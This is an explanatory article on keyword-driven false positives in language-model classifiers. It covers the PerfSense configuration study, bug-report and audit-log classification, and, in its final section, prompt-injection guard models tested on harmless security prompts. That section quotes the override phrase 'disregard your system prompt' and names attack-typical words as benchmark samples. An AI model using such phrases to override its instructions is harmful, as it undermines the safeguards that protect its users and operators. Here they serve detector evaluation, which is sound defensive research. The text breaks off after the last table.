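# Keyword-driven false positives in language-model classifiers

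## How language models classify text, and what a keyword-driven false positive is

The database Apache Cassandra has a setting named gc_log_threshold_in_ms, which determines how long a pause for garbage collection ("gc") must last before Cassandra logs it. Garbage collection is the process by which a running program reclaims memory it no longer needs. A tool built on a large language model wrongly labelled the setting as one that affects performance. *Identifying Performance-Sensitive Configurations in Software Systems through Code Analysis with LLM Agents* (Wang, Kim and Chen, 2024) attributes the error to the keyword "gc".

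A keyword-driven false positive is an item that a classifier wrongly puts in a class but would have left out if the item had not contained a particular topical word. Such a word is a surface cue, a feature of the wording that a program can detect without understanding the text. Relying on surface cues is one form of what machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning.

### From prompt to label

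Text classification means assigning each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Older methods learn the classes from many labelled texts. A common one counts how often each word occurs and learns which counts go with which class, so it depends entirely on keywords. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and, through further training, to follow instructions. An LLM classifier is an LLM that someone uses to assign one of a fixed set of labels to an input. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, describe LLM classifiers as attractive because a model with background knowledge might tell classes apart even where all the texts share a subject and word counts hardly separate them.

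The classifier receives a prompt, which normally contains a description of the class, the item and the names of the permitted labels. It can be very short. One prompt in *System1-Arena* (2026) begins "You are a classifier. Read the input and answer the question." The input, the question and a list of lettered options follow, with a request to reply with one label. For a software setting, the question would be whether it is performance-sensitive, and the labels would be "yes" and "no".

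There are two ways to get a label out of the model. The first uses its probabilities. At the point where the answer starts, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the user keeps only the scores of the label tokens. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning the scores z₁ to z_K of K labels into probabilities:

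p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a setting without the letters "gc" in its name gets a score of 0.5 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The probability of "yes" is then 38%, so with a threshold of 50% the label is "no". If adding the letters raises the score for "yes" by 1 and changes nothing else, the probability rises to 62% and the label becomes "yes". If the score for "yes" had already been 1.5 without the letters, the classifier would have flagged the setting anyway, and the error would not be keyword-driven even though the keyword was present.

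The second way is to let the model write its answer, then search the text for a label. The search nearly always finds one. In the first experiment of Proboszcz and Cichosz, at most 0.03% of the answers for any combination of dataset and prompt contained no recognisable label. But a written "yes" comes without a probability, so the user can't see how close the decision was or raise a threshold to reduce false alarms. Proboszcz and Cichosz compared written one-word answers with token probabilities on 15 sets of medical abstracts, where the model had to pick out those that experts had accepted for a review of a group of drugs. Their score reaches 1 when every accepted abstract ranks above every rejected one. Written answers averaged 0.23 and token probabilities 0.36. However, token probabilities are not available for every commercial model.

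A user can convey what the class means in several ways. Zero-shot prompting uses only a description of the class and the label names. Few-shot prompting adds some items with their correct labels to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled items, adjusting its weights to fit them.

In the drug reviews, one example raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.43 and three raised it to 0.47, provided that they resembled the abstract being classified. Three examples picked at random gave no improvement. Even the best few-shot prompts only came close to naïve Bayes, a simple word-counting method, which scored 0.5, though the models were small or mid-size and well behind the best of late 2026. Fine-tuning can bring a larger gain. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which sorted German survey answers about why people took part, it raised a GPT model's score from 0.71 to 0.87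 out of 1. The advantage depends on the kind of class. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned one at telling positive from negative sentiment, while fine-tuned models beat most of them on genre and topic, where the classes follow specific guidelines. "Performance-sensitive" is probably closer to the genre and topic classes, since its everyday meaning doesn't settle which cases count.

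A model may not apply a definition even when the prompt includes it. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this by attaching each written definition to the wrong label. For example, if the definition of a rally appears under the label "march", a model that follows the definitions should call a rally a march. On news reports of American protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the label that the swapped definitions called for in 11% of cases and kept the original label in 56%. In a smaller trial, the larger Llama-3.3-70B gave the swapped label in 25% of cases and the original in 57%. Fine-tuning made the models favor the original labels more in every combination of model and dataset that Mishra and colleagues tested, and it did not reliably make them follow the definitions more. Although the swap is artificial, it shows that a label's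 name and the training data also influence the model's answers, and that good accuracy on ordinary items is weak evidence that the model is using the definition.

### Counting the errors

For a class such as "performance-sensitive", a classifier can be right or wrong in two ways each. A true positive is a sensitive setting that it flags, and a false negative is a sensitive setting that it misses. A false positive is a setting that it flags although the setting is not sensitive, and a true negative is one that it rightly leaves alone. Four rates follow from these counts:

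- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the class.
- Recall is the share of items in the class that the classifier finds.
- The false-positive rate is the share of items outside the class that the classifier flags.
- The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the class.

A hypothetical system has 1,000 settings, of which 100 are performance-sensitive. The other 900 are not, but 200 of them have a performance keyword such as "memory" in their names. These 200 are cue-present negatives, meaning they contain the cue but do not belong to the class.

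| Settings | Number | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-sensitive | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Not sensitive, with keyword | 200 | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| Not sensitive, no keyword | 700 | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 270 | 730 | 27% |

Recall is high, at 90%, but precision is 33% (90 out of 270), so two out of three flagged settings an engineer checks are false alarms. The overall false-positive rate is 20% (180 out of 900), but the rate is 55% for negatives with a keyword and 10% for the rest. Negatives with a keyword make up 22% of all negatives and produce 61% of the false alarms.

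The keyword caused an estimated 90 of those 110 false alarms, since the classifier would have flagged 20 of the 200 settings anyway at the 10% rate of the other negatives. This estimate assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. They may not be, because a setting with "memory" in its name is more likely to have something to do with memory, which may make it harder to classify. If the estimate is right, removing the keyword's effect on the negatives would cut the flagged settings to 180 and raise precision to 50%, with recall unchanged.

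Precision also depends on the base rate, which is a property of the items and not of the classifier. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With the same recall and false-positive rate as in the example, precision would be 82% if half of the settings were sensitive and 4% if one in a hundred were. Overlooking this dependence on the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces through the literature on classifier evaluation. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, puts GPT-5.1's precision at 4% when the base rate is 2%, so about 24 of every 25 flagged entries are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand breaks a content policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1%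 makes about half of the detections false. A keyword that slightly raises the false-positive rate can therefore greatly reduce precision for a rare class, but would have little effect if half of the items were positive.

Precision can also differ between classes within one system. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports values from 93% down to 13% for a classifier that sorted security incidents into categories. A single overall figure would have hidden the categories with low precision, much as the 20% in the example hides the 55%.

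### Errors that look similar

When a classifier wrongly flags an item that contains a keyword, the keyword may not be the reason. Three other errors produce the same result, and each needs a different fix.

A general tendency to answer "yes" can also cause false positives. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the system's name, the setting's name and a definition, and it flagged most settings. Across seven systems, its recall averaged 93% and its precision 50%. Flagging every setting would have given an average precision of 51%, so ChatGPT's answers barely separated sensitive settings from the rest. Many of the wrongly flagged names may have contained performance words, but a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything would have flagged those settings under any name.

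Some models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, put simple questions about words like "probably" and "might" to 29 models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. Most models had a fixed preference for one answer, but which answer they preferred varied. On plainly worded questions, the small Qwen3-0.6B was right 99.7% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 3% of the time when it was "no", whereas Granite 3.2 did far better when the answer was "no". Only nine models beat chance on their weaker answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean towards "no" in five models that classified English legal texts. When he replaced a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") with a yes/no question, the answers equivalent to "no" rose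 by 31% to 203%. The lean therefore has to be measured for each model and each wording. In the 1,000-settings example, a lean towards "yes" would raise the false alarms in both groups of negatives, so it could explain the 10% but probably not the gap between 10% and 55%.

Errors caused by a vague class definition are harder to tell apart from keyword-driven ones. Wang and colleagues define performance-sensitive settings as those that "affect performance when their values change", which leaves open how large the effect must be. Writing more lines to a log takes some time, if very little, so a classifier that counts any effect would flag gc_log_threshold_in_ms by following the definition literally. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) models a comparable gap in political science. If the full definition of a protest excludes violent events but the annotators' instructions omit that exclusion,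 people and language models will both include violent events, and will agree with each other but not with the full definition. Models may also differ in how they interpret instructions that leave a judgment open. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama and Gemma models both had trouble distinguishing between politicians' claiming credit, sharing credit and merely describing something, but their errors fell into different classes. Errors of this sort depend on the item's meaning, so they should persist when a rewording removes the keyword, and fixing them requires a better definition.

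In the third case, the classifier is right and the reference label, the answer that counts as correct in the evaluation, is wrong. If 20 of the 110 flagged cue-present negatives turn out to be performance-sensitive, precision rises from 33% to 41% with no change to the classifier. Errors in reference labels are common enough to matter. Mishra and colleagues found forty identical texts with conflicting labels in the training data for American protests. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), benchmark labels stay unchanged after release, and later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Labels were wrong or debatable for 81% of the items that the audit's statistical indicator marked as suspicious, and for 3% of the others. *amc* (2025), which describes a classifier for astronomy papers, reports that reviewing a small sample exposed faults in both the system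 and the dataset. The paper recommends a reference set of about a hundred items on which several reviewers have agreed.

The reference label for gc_log_threshold_in_ms is correct. Apache Cassandra's *Cassandra Documentation* gives a default of 200 milliseconds and says operators can adjust the threshold to reduce logging. *CASSANDRA 11715*, an entry in the project's issue tracker, explains that operators often aim for pauses of up to 500 milliseconds, so pauses just above 200 are acceptable to them and only clutter the log. Changing the threshold affects which pauses Cassandra logs but not how long they last.

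## What the study of performance settings found

Wang and colleagues found the error with gc_log_threshold_in_ms while testing PerfSense, a tool they built to pick out the settings that deserve a performance test. Engineers usually find out whether a setting affects performance by running the system under load with different values, which takes a long time when there are hundreds of settings. Wang and colleagues prioritized recall over precision because a setting that PerfSense misses may never be tested, while a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test.

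### How PerfSense labels a setting

PerfSense runs on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already behind the company's best when the study came out. Some prompts tell the model that it is a developer and others that it is a performance expert. Wang and colleagues call these two roles agents, a common name for programs in which a language model chooses the next step. For key_cache_size_in_mb, which sets the size of one of Cassandra's in-memory caches, the process runs as follows:

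1. A conventional program-analysis tool finds the method (a named block of code) that reads the setting, then follows the chain of calls to related methods. Here it arrives at initKeyCache, which creates the cache. PerfSense also fetches the official description of the setting, if there is one.
2. The developer agent reviews this material. It has to explain what the setting does, estimate how often the code runs and consider whether the code may affect memory or execution time.
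3. The expert agent reads the code and the review. If it needs to see more, it returns the name of another method, and the developer agent fetches and reviews that one too. The exchange continues until the expert agent has no further requests.
4. The expert agent receives everything collected so far, along with some background on performance-sensitive settings, and labels the setting as sensitive or insensitive.

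The model never sees labelled examples. By the last step, it may have seen a word such as "memory" in the setting's name, the code, the description or the developer agent's review.

### How accurate it was

Wang and colleagues tested PerfSense on seven open-source Java systems with a total of 227 settings, more than half of them in Cassandra. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had produced the reference labels for an earlier tool, *DiagConfig*, by changing the settings and measuring the systems' throughput. Wang and colleagues adjusted some of these labels after reading the code and documentation. Because GPT-3.5's answers can vary between runs, they ran everything five times and averaged the results.

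PerfSense reached an average accuracy (the share of all labels that are right) of 64.77%, with 61.47% precision and 83.95% recall. The same model had an accuracy of 50.36% when given only the names and a definition.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself. One gives the accuracy of answering "yes" every time. The other gives PerfSense's false positives out of all its decisions on non-sensitive settings over five runs. The accuracies in the bottom row are averages over the seven systems.

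| System | Settings | Sensitive | PerfSense accuracy | Name-only accuracy | Always "yes" | PerfSense false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 133 | 76 | 64% | 57% | 57% | 172 of 285 |
| DConverter | 23 | 5 | 66% | 27% | 22% | 39 of 90 |
| Prevayler | 12 | 8 | 75% | 67% | 67% | 12 of 20 |
| Batik | 21 | 8 | 72% | 34% | 38% | 15 of 65 |
| Catena | 12 | 6 | 47% | 50% | 50% | 28 of 30 |
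| Sunflow | 6 | 4 | 53% | 67% | 67% | 10 of 10 |
| H2 | 20 | 11 | 76% | 51% | 55% | 12 of 45 |
| All seven | 227 | 118 | 65% | 50% | 51% | 288 of 545 |

Reading the code clearly helped PerfSense, which was on average 14 percentage points more accurate than answering "yes" every time, though it did worse than that on Catena and Sunflow, two small systems where it flagged almost everything. PerfSense still flagged more than half of the settings it should have left alone.

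Wang and colleagues could compare DiagConfig with PerfSense only on Cassandra, where their accuracies were close, at 61.75% and 64.01% respectively. But DiagConfig made very different errors, with a precision of 87.88% and a recall of only 38.26%. DiagConfig traces how a setting's value travels through the code and passes the result to a classifier trained on settings from other systems. In their own evaluation, Chen and colleagues counted 5 false positives for DiagConfig and 41 for a tool that analyses documentation. This fits the idea that working from text about a setting produces false alarms, although the tools differ in many other ways.

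The name-only prompt, which gave the model little besides the setting's name, is useless for finding keyword errors because the model flagged most settings, sensitive or not. The percentages for Cassandra imply that it answered "yes" in 664 of 665 decisions, including all 285 on settings that are not sensitive. It flagged gc_log_threshold_in_ms in every run, as it did every other insensitive setting. On DConverter, it flagged 89% of the insensitive settings and 84% of the sensitive ones.

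### Five causes of error

Wang and colleagues then examined 362 of PerfSense's misclassifications by hand. For a random fifth of these, they read the messages between the agents, along with the source code and documentation, and listed the causes of the errors. They then applied the list to the remaining errors and needed no new categories. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

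| Cause | Share | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear evidence that the setting is sensitive | 54.1% | 196 | column_index_cache_size_in_kb (Cassandra), flagged because it limits how much index data stays in memory |
| Misunderstood requirement | 26.8% | 97 | _prevalenceDirectory (Prevayler), flagged because the model assumed that the location of files affects performance |
| Wrong interpretation of an operation's effect | 10.0% | 36 | BACKGROUND_COLOR (Batik), missed although the choice of color can affect rendering |
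| Performance-related keyword | 8.0% | 29 | gc_log_threshold_in_ms (Cassandra), flagged because of "gc" |
| Hallucination, meaning an invented statement | 1.1% | 4 | hinted_handoff_enabled (Cassandra), missed after the model stated that it concerned the names of applications |

The 362 errors include both false positives and false negatives, since the BACKGROUND_COLOR and hinted_handoff_enabled examples are false negatives. The keyword category contains only false positives, because Wang and colleagues define it as insensitive settings that the model labels sensitive. They name "memory" and "scalability" as typical keywords, but gc_log_threshold_in_ms is the only setting they discuss from this category.

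Their explanation is that LLMs are "trained using natural language texts so they are sensitive to keywords", which makes the model more likely to answer "yes" when the prompt contains performance words. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study does not test it, and it would apply equally to the settings with performance words that the model classified correctly.

### How much the 8% amounts to

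The 8% is the share of misclassifications caused by keywords (29 of 362), not the share of settings that keywords cause the tool to get wrong. The misclassifications come from five runs over the same 227 settings, so some settings are counted more than once. Keyword errors make up 2.6% of the 1,135 decisions in those runs.

Among the false positives alone, keywords account for about one in ten. The paper does not give the number of false positives, but it can be calculated from its precision and recall figures. DConverter, for example, has 5 sensitive settings, which makes 25 decisions over five runs. A recall of 100% means that PerfSense flagged all 25, and a precision of 39.06% means that it raised 64 flags, so 39 were false. The same calculation for the other systems brings the total to 288 false positives.

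The reconstruction does not match the paper perfectly. It also yields 104 missed settings, for a total of 392 errors, which is 30 more than Wang and colleagues examined. They do not explain the difference. The estimate would hardly change if all 30 were false positives, since the keyword share among the false positives they did examine would then be 11%.

Removing the 29 errors would help only a little. With decisions pooled across all seven systems, precision would rise from 63% to 65%, and the false-positive rate would fall from 53% to 48%. Even this small improvement assumes that PerfSense would have classified all 29 settings correctly without the keyword.

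The 29 errors probably came from only a few different settings. Wang and colleagues report that results were similar from run to run, so a setting that caused an error in one run would often have caused one in others. Six settings could produce 29 errors over five runs. A share based on so few cases could easily differ considerably for another set of systems.

Precision would also be lower on most real systems, because sensitive settings made up 52% of the sample. *The Same Only Different* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2025) measured 1,694 settings in ten widely used systems and found only 21% sensitive. If PerfSense kept the same recall and false-positive rate at that base rate, its precision would be about 29%, or 32% without the keyword errors, so most of the false alarms an engineer had to check would have causes other than keywords.

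### Whether the keywords were the cause

Wang and colleagues assigned the causes by reading what the agents wrote. A transcript can show that the model mentioned garbage collection before it answered "yes", but not that it would otherwise have answered "no". They could have tested this directly by renaming a setting and running the tool again, but they did not. They also do not report how many settings with performance words in their names PerfSense classified correctly, so the error rate for those settings can't be compared with the rate for the rest.

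The general tendency to answer "yes" is a serious alternative explanation. PerfSense flagged 60% of Cassandra's insensitive settings, and Wang and colleagues attributed most of its errors to causes other than keywords. PerfSense would presumably have flagged some of the settings in the keyword category whatever their names, in which case the 8% figure is too high.

It could also be too low. The five percentages add up to 100%, so each error was counted under a single cause, though several may have contributed. The name column_index_cache_size_in_kb contains "cache", which is at least as strongly associated with performance as "gc". Wang and colleagues filed this error under missing evidence because the model plausibly explained how the setting could affect performance. The word may have prompted that explanation, but no one could tell from the transcript whether it did.

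PerfSense's prompts make the effect of a single word harder to isolate. The developer agent has to consider memory and execution time for every setting, so its review may well contain "memory" even when the setting only names a folder. The expert agent receives that review before it decides, and its prompt describes its job as analysing performance. The review, the prompt or both could push the model towards "yes" even if the setting's name has no effect.

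The setting gc_log_threshold_in_ms has "gc" in its name, and its code and description are also about garbage-collection pauses. Changing "gc" to a neutral word in the name alone would leave the topic visible, so a proper test would have to vary the name and the retrieved text separately.

The paper's sample prompt suggests another possible source of false positives. It describes key_cache_size_in_mb with the sentence "Specify the way Cassandra allocates and manages memtable memory," which Apache Cassandra's documentation uses for a different setting, memtable_allocation_type. This may only be a slip in preparing the illustration. But if the tool itself made such mix-ups, a performance word from an unrelated setting's description could end up in the prompt, and a reader of the transcript might blame the wrong text.

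### Which answers were really wrong

In more than half of the 362 errors, Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence of sensitivity in the code or documentation. Some of these may be errors in the reference labels. They say the model's reasoning about column_index_cache_size_in_kb seems valid, although the setting is labeled as not sensitive. The Apache Cassandra documentation supports the model's reasoning. When the index information for an entry exceeds the configured size, Cassandra reads it from disk instead of keeping it in memory. Reading from disk is normally slower, but whether the difference shows up in a test depends on how large the entries are and how often the test needs them.

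Part of the trouble is that the labels and the prompts use different criteria for sensitivity. Chen and colleagues measured throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, while the developer agent's instructions also mention memory. A setting that uses more memory without slowing the system down is therefore labeled insensitive, even though it is arguably sensitive under the prompt's criteria.

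Developers often count memory use as performance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Auto-Adjusting Performance-Related Configurations*, studied 80 developer changes to performance-related settings in Cassandra and three other large systems. In 39 cases, the setting affected memory or disk use. In 40, it mattered only under certain conditions, such as while the system was redistributing data between machines. A test that never creates those conditions would find no effect, so the setting would get the label "not sensitive" even though it can matter a great deal in use.

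There is also disagreement about how large an effect must be to count. Liang and colleagues changed one setting at a time under three or four workloads and called it sensitive if average performance moved by more than 5% under any of them. They describe this threshold as standard in the field, citing DiagConfig as an example. They also had experienced engineers identify sensitive settings from the manuals, first filtering by words such as "cache", "cpu" and "timeout" and then reading more closely. Only 41% of the 778 settings the engineers selected passed the 5% test.

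So people who start from keywords and then read the documentation also raise many false alarms. But of the engineers' 462 false positives, 61% had only a small effect, changing performance by between 1% and 5%, and almost all the rest changed it by less than 1%. KeepAlive in the web server Apache HTTPD, for example, changed performance by at most 2.34%. If the threshold had been 1%, the same selection would have had a precision of about 77%.

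Some of PerfSense's false positives may also be settings with a real but small effect, since its definition sets no threshold. If all 196 cases without clear evidence were disputable and excluded, the keyword category's share of errors would rise from 8% to 17%, with no change in the number of keyword errors. That is an extreme case, since a lack of documentary evidence does not make a measured label wrong.

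### Later versions

Wang (2025) presented a later version of the tool, called PerfAware, at a student research competition in *Identifying Performance-Sensitive Configurations in Software Systems with LLM-Driven Agents*. The paper has no new analysis of the tool's errors, and its abstract does not mention keywords. The abstract reports an average accuracy of 70.55% on seven Java systems, compared with 58.47% for a plain LLM and 60.87% for the best earlier method.

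The improvement is hard to interpret. Between the two versions, the plain LLM's score rose by 8 points and the earlier method's score fell slightly, which suggests that the labels or the selection of settings changed along with the tool. The step-by-step requests for more code mainly raised recall in the 2024 study but mainly raised precision in 2025. PerfAware may therefore produce fewer false alarms, but the abstract doesn't give a count of them.

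Wang and colleagues had not revised their original paper by July 2025, and Wang's publication list in June 2026 included the student version but no full-length successor. Later research has mostly addressed related problems. For example, *LLM4Perf* (Wang, Li and Ding, 2025) uses language models to choose which combinations of settings to measure when modelling a system's performance. No one appears to have repeated the analysis of PerfSense's errors with a newer model, so the 8% figure applies only to GPT-3.5 with these prompts.

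## The same error in bug reports, security logs and safety filters

Researchers have blamed topical words for false positives in several other tasks, some with much newer models than PerfSense's GPT-3.5. Most of this evidence has the same weakness as the PerfSense study, because the researchers did not check what the model would have answered without the word. Tests of safety filters come closer, because they compare harmless prompts with different numbers of suspicious words and, in one case, reword a single prompt.

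### Bug reports

A concurrency bug is a fault in how parts of a program that run at the same time work together. In a deadlock, for example, two parts wait for each other forever. Researchers usually look for these bugs by searching thousands of bug reports for words such as "race", "lock" and "deadlock". Shao, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Identifying Concurrency Bug Reports via Linguistic Patterns*, found that such searches had a precision of 53.8% on reports from Hadoop and 36.3% on reports from Spark, both systems for processing large amounts of data. One wrong match for "lock" describes a fault that appears when an Android phone's screen is locked. Another is a question about the features of a lock, so it concerns concurrency but doesn't report a bug.

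Keyword search hardly works for some classes of bug. A scalability fault appears only once a system grows past a certain size. For example, a log message that lists every machine about to leave the system can use up the memory when there are thousands of them. In *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues (2026) searched more than 199,000 reports from ten systems for terms such as "scalability", "cluster", "performance" and "out of memory". Of the 10,046 matches, 99% were wrong. Eight people then spent over a year going through the reports by hand and found 444 real faults, 78% of which contained none of the search terms.

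Zhu and colleagues used no language model for this search, so their result is only a baseline for how badly a classifier would do on this class if it relied on those words alone. Keywords are a better guide to concurrency bugs. Shao and colleagues matched single words from their own list against 3,640 GitHub reports and found 98% of the concurrency bugs, though with a precision of only 12%.

An LLM should do better, since it can tell a locked screen from a lock in a program. Shao and colleagues tested five models on the same GitHub reports, of which 182 (5%) described concurrency bugs. They ran GPT-4o on the full set and, to save money, ran the other models on parts of it. Each model classified reports with and without example patterns in the prompt. The patterns ranged from single words ("lock") to a judgment about the whole report ("Root cause: lock issue").

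The false-positive rates in the table are estimates calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, on the assumption that the smaller samples also contained 5% concurrency bugs.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision with patterns | Recall with patterns | False-positive rate with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 12% | 98% | 38% | – | – | – |
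| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 88% | 73% | 9% | 97% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 94% | 28% | 31% | 93% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 82% | 14% | 24% | 98% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 90% | 22% | 26% | 98% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19% | 92% | 21% | 21% | 98% | 19% |

Without the patterns, GPT-4o was barely more precise than the word list, and GPT-3.5 was worse. But precision was low partly because these bugs are rare. At the base rate in the PerfSense study, where about half of the settings were sensitive, GPT-4o's precision would be about 78%.

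The patterns helped GPT-4o most. With them, its precision reached 32% on reports from five other projects and 41% on reports written after October 2023. GPT-5's recall rose a lot but its precision barely rose, which suggests that the patterns mainly made it more likely to answer "yes". This may be because many of the patterns are topical words and the answer in the paper's sample prompt is "Yes".

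Shao and colleagues illustrate the errors with bug report Druid-9736. A user of Druid, a database for analyzing large datasets, wrote that a calculation had stopped working after an upgrade and that going back to the older version fixed it. The error message contained the name "java.util.concurrent.ExecutionException". Java's java.util.concurrent library runs tasks in parallel, and an ExecutionException means that one of those tasks failed, for any reason. GPT-4 concluded that the report involved a concurrency problem, but the actual cause was a faulty configuration. The case closely resembles gc_log_threshold_in_ms, where "gc" also names the topic correctly but doesn't determine the label.

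According to Shao and colleagues, the models struggle to distinguish real concurrency bugs from reports that merely mention terms such as "ExecutionException" or "ThreadPool", and asking them to reason step by step did not solve this. But the researchers never removed such a term from a report to see whether the answer changed. The question itself could also be responsible, since they observed that models read too much into a report when asked directly about concurrency.

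A vague definition probably explains less of the problem. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model that reached 91% precision on the GitHub reports, so the reports usually contain enough information to classify them correctly. But fine-tuning also teaches a model the labelers' conventions, so some of the general models' errors may still be disagreements about what counts as a concurrency bug.

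### Security logs

An operating system can keep an audit log, which records the programs that ran, the files they used and the machines they contacted. When an alarm goes off, a security team reads the log to decide whether there was an attack. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave this task to five models. The researchers cut the logs into chunks that would fit in a prompt, normally 400 lines each, and counted a chunk as flagged only if the model rated it highly suspicious.

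GPT-5 raised far fewer false alarms than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 21 harmless chunks that Anand and colleagues had recorded themselves, GPT-5 flagged 3 (14%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 18 (86%). On 145 harmless chunks from a public dataset, GPT-5 flagged 12 (8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 (80%). Both models caught all ten attacks, so GPT-5 did not get its lower rate by missing more of them. The 166 chunks come from only 15 recordings, so the samples are effectively smaller than these counts suggest. Anand and colleagues chose five of the recordings because an existing detector had raised a false alarm on them, which probably makes them harder than ordinary logs.

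To find out why the models erred, Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false positives shared by at least four of the five models. Fourteen came from this task and the rest from two related ones, in which the models had to find particular kinds of attacker activity. In 18 of the 19, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or scheduled tasks. GPT-5 mini, for example, flagged files such as login_keys_64bit.bat for their "names strongly suggesting credential or keycapture behavior". In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro called the running of a task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence", and GPT-5 cited the file name DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat.

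Unlike "gc", a name such as DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat was probably clear to the models. The file may well delete security records, and attackers do this to cover their tracks. Whether the activity was innocent depended on who had set it up and why. Anand and colleagues considered the labels debatable for four of the 19 cases, including one in which someone had turned off a system integrity check.

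The models' explanations also rarely cited names alone. In 17 of the 19 cases, they mentioned the order of events, such as one program starting another with full system privileges, so at least 16 cited both names and order. The 19 cases are also a small and unusual selection. The analysis of names does not cover another 350 false positives that came from only one or two models each.

Anand and colleagues did not rename any files, but another of their comparisons suggests that names alone cannot explain the errors. They had some recordings both as a raw log and as a condensed version that lists which program did what to which file or machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 86% of the chunks in the condensed version and 22% in the raw version, although both covered the same five harmless recordings and should contain largely the same names. Across all models and tasks, there were 75 false positives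 on recordings that existed in both versions, and only one occurred in both.

Part of the difference may come from how the logs were split, since a raw chunk covers less activity than a condensed one. Longer chunks give a model more chances to find something suspicious. When Anand and colleagues doubled the condensed chunks to 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged all of them.

### Safety filters

A guard model is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of another model for harmful or manipulative content. It may look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make the other model abandon its instructions. If a guard model mistakes a harmless question for an attack, the user doesn't get an answer. People who ask about security are especially likely to run into this, because their questions share many words with attacks.

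Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured how often this error occurs with 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and similar subjects. They took 872 of the prompts from public collections and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. A second person judged whether 200 of the prompts were harmless without seeing the first person's labels, and the two agreed on 199.

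The table compares these prompts with 1,848 ordinary harmless ones from the same benchmark. For the first four detectors, the figures for ordinary prompts are calculated from the paper's recall and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall in one number).

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 6% | 18% |
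| ProtectAI | 5% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 45% | 80% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained by Shire and Kim | 1% | 38% |
| DistilBERT, trained by Shire and Kim | 2% | 47% |
| Word-count model, trained by Shire and Kim | 5% | 41% |
| Fixed list of keywords and phrases | 0% | 23% |

Every detector flagged far more of the security-related prompts, and four of the seven trained detectors did worse on them than a fixed list of keywords and phrases. Llama Guard 3-1B is the only one built on a large language model; the others use word counts or much smaller language models that can classify text but not hold a conversation.

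However, the two groups of prompts differ in more than vocabulary. Shire and Kim marked the public prompts that were phrased as instructions to play a role, imagine a situation or run a command. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of these and 25% of the other public prompts, so phrasing matters too. Even 25% is far above the 1% for ordinary prompts, but the ordinary prompts resembled the detector's training data, so some of the gap may reflect unfamiliar material. The detector's false positives also had high confidence scores. In one training run, it gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts at least a 90% probability of being an attack.

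The word-count model is the only one for which there is direct evidence that particular words cause the errors. It adds up a weight for each word and short phrase, so anyone can look up what each one contributes. Words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" push the score strongly towards "attack". The model assigned a 72% probability of attack to a request to explain the danger of the phrase "disregard your system prompt" in legal software, and 85% to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks. Shire and Kim suspect that the neural detectors have learned similar associations, but they did not test this.

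A second set of harmless prompts, NotInject, can show whether more suspicious words lead to more errors. It contains 113 prompts with one word typical of prompt injections, 113 with two and 113 with three. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight guard models on NotInject, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the share of these harmless prompts that each model flagged.

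| Guard model | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

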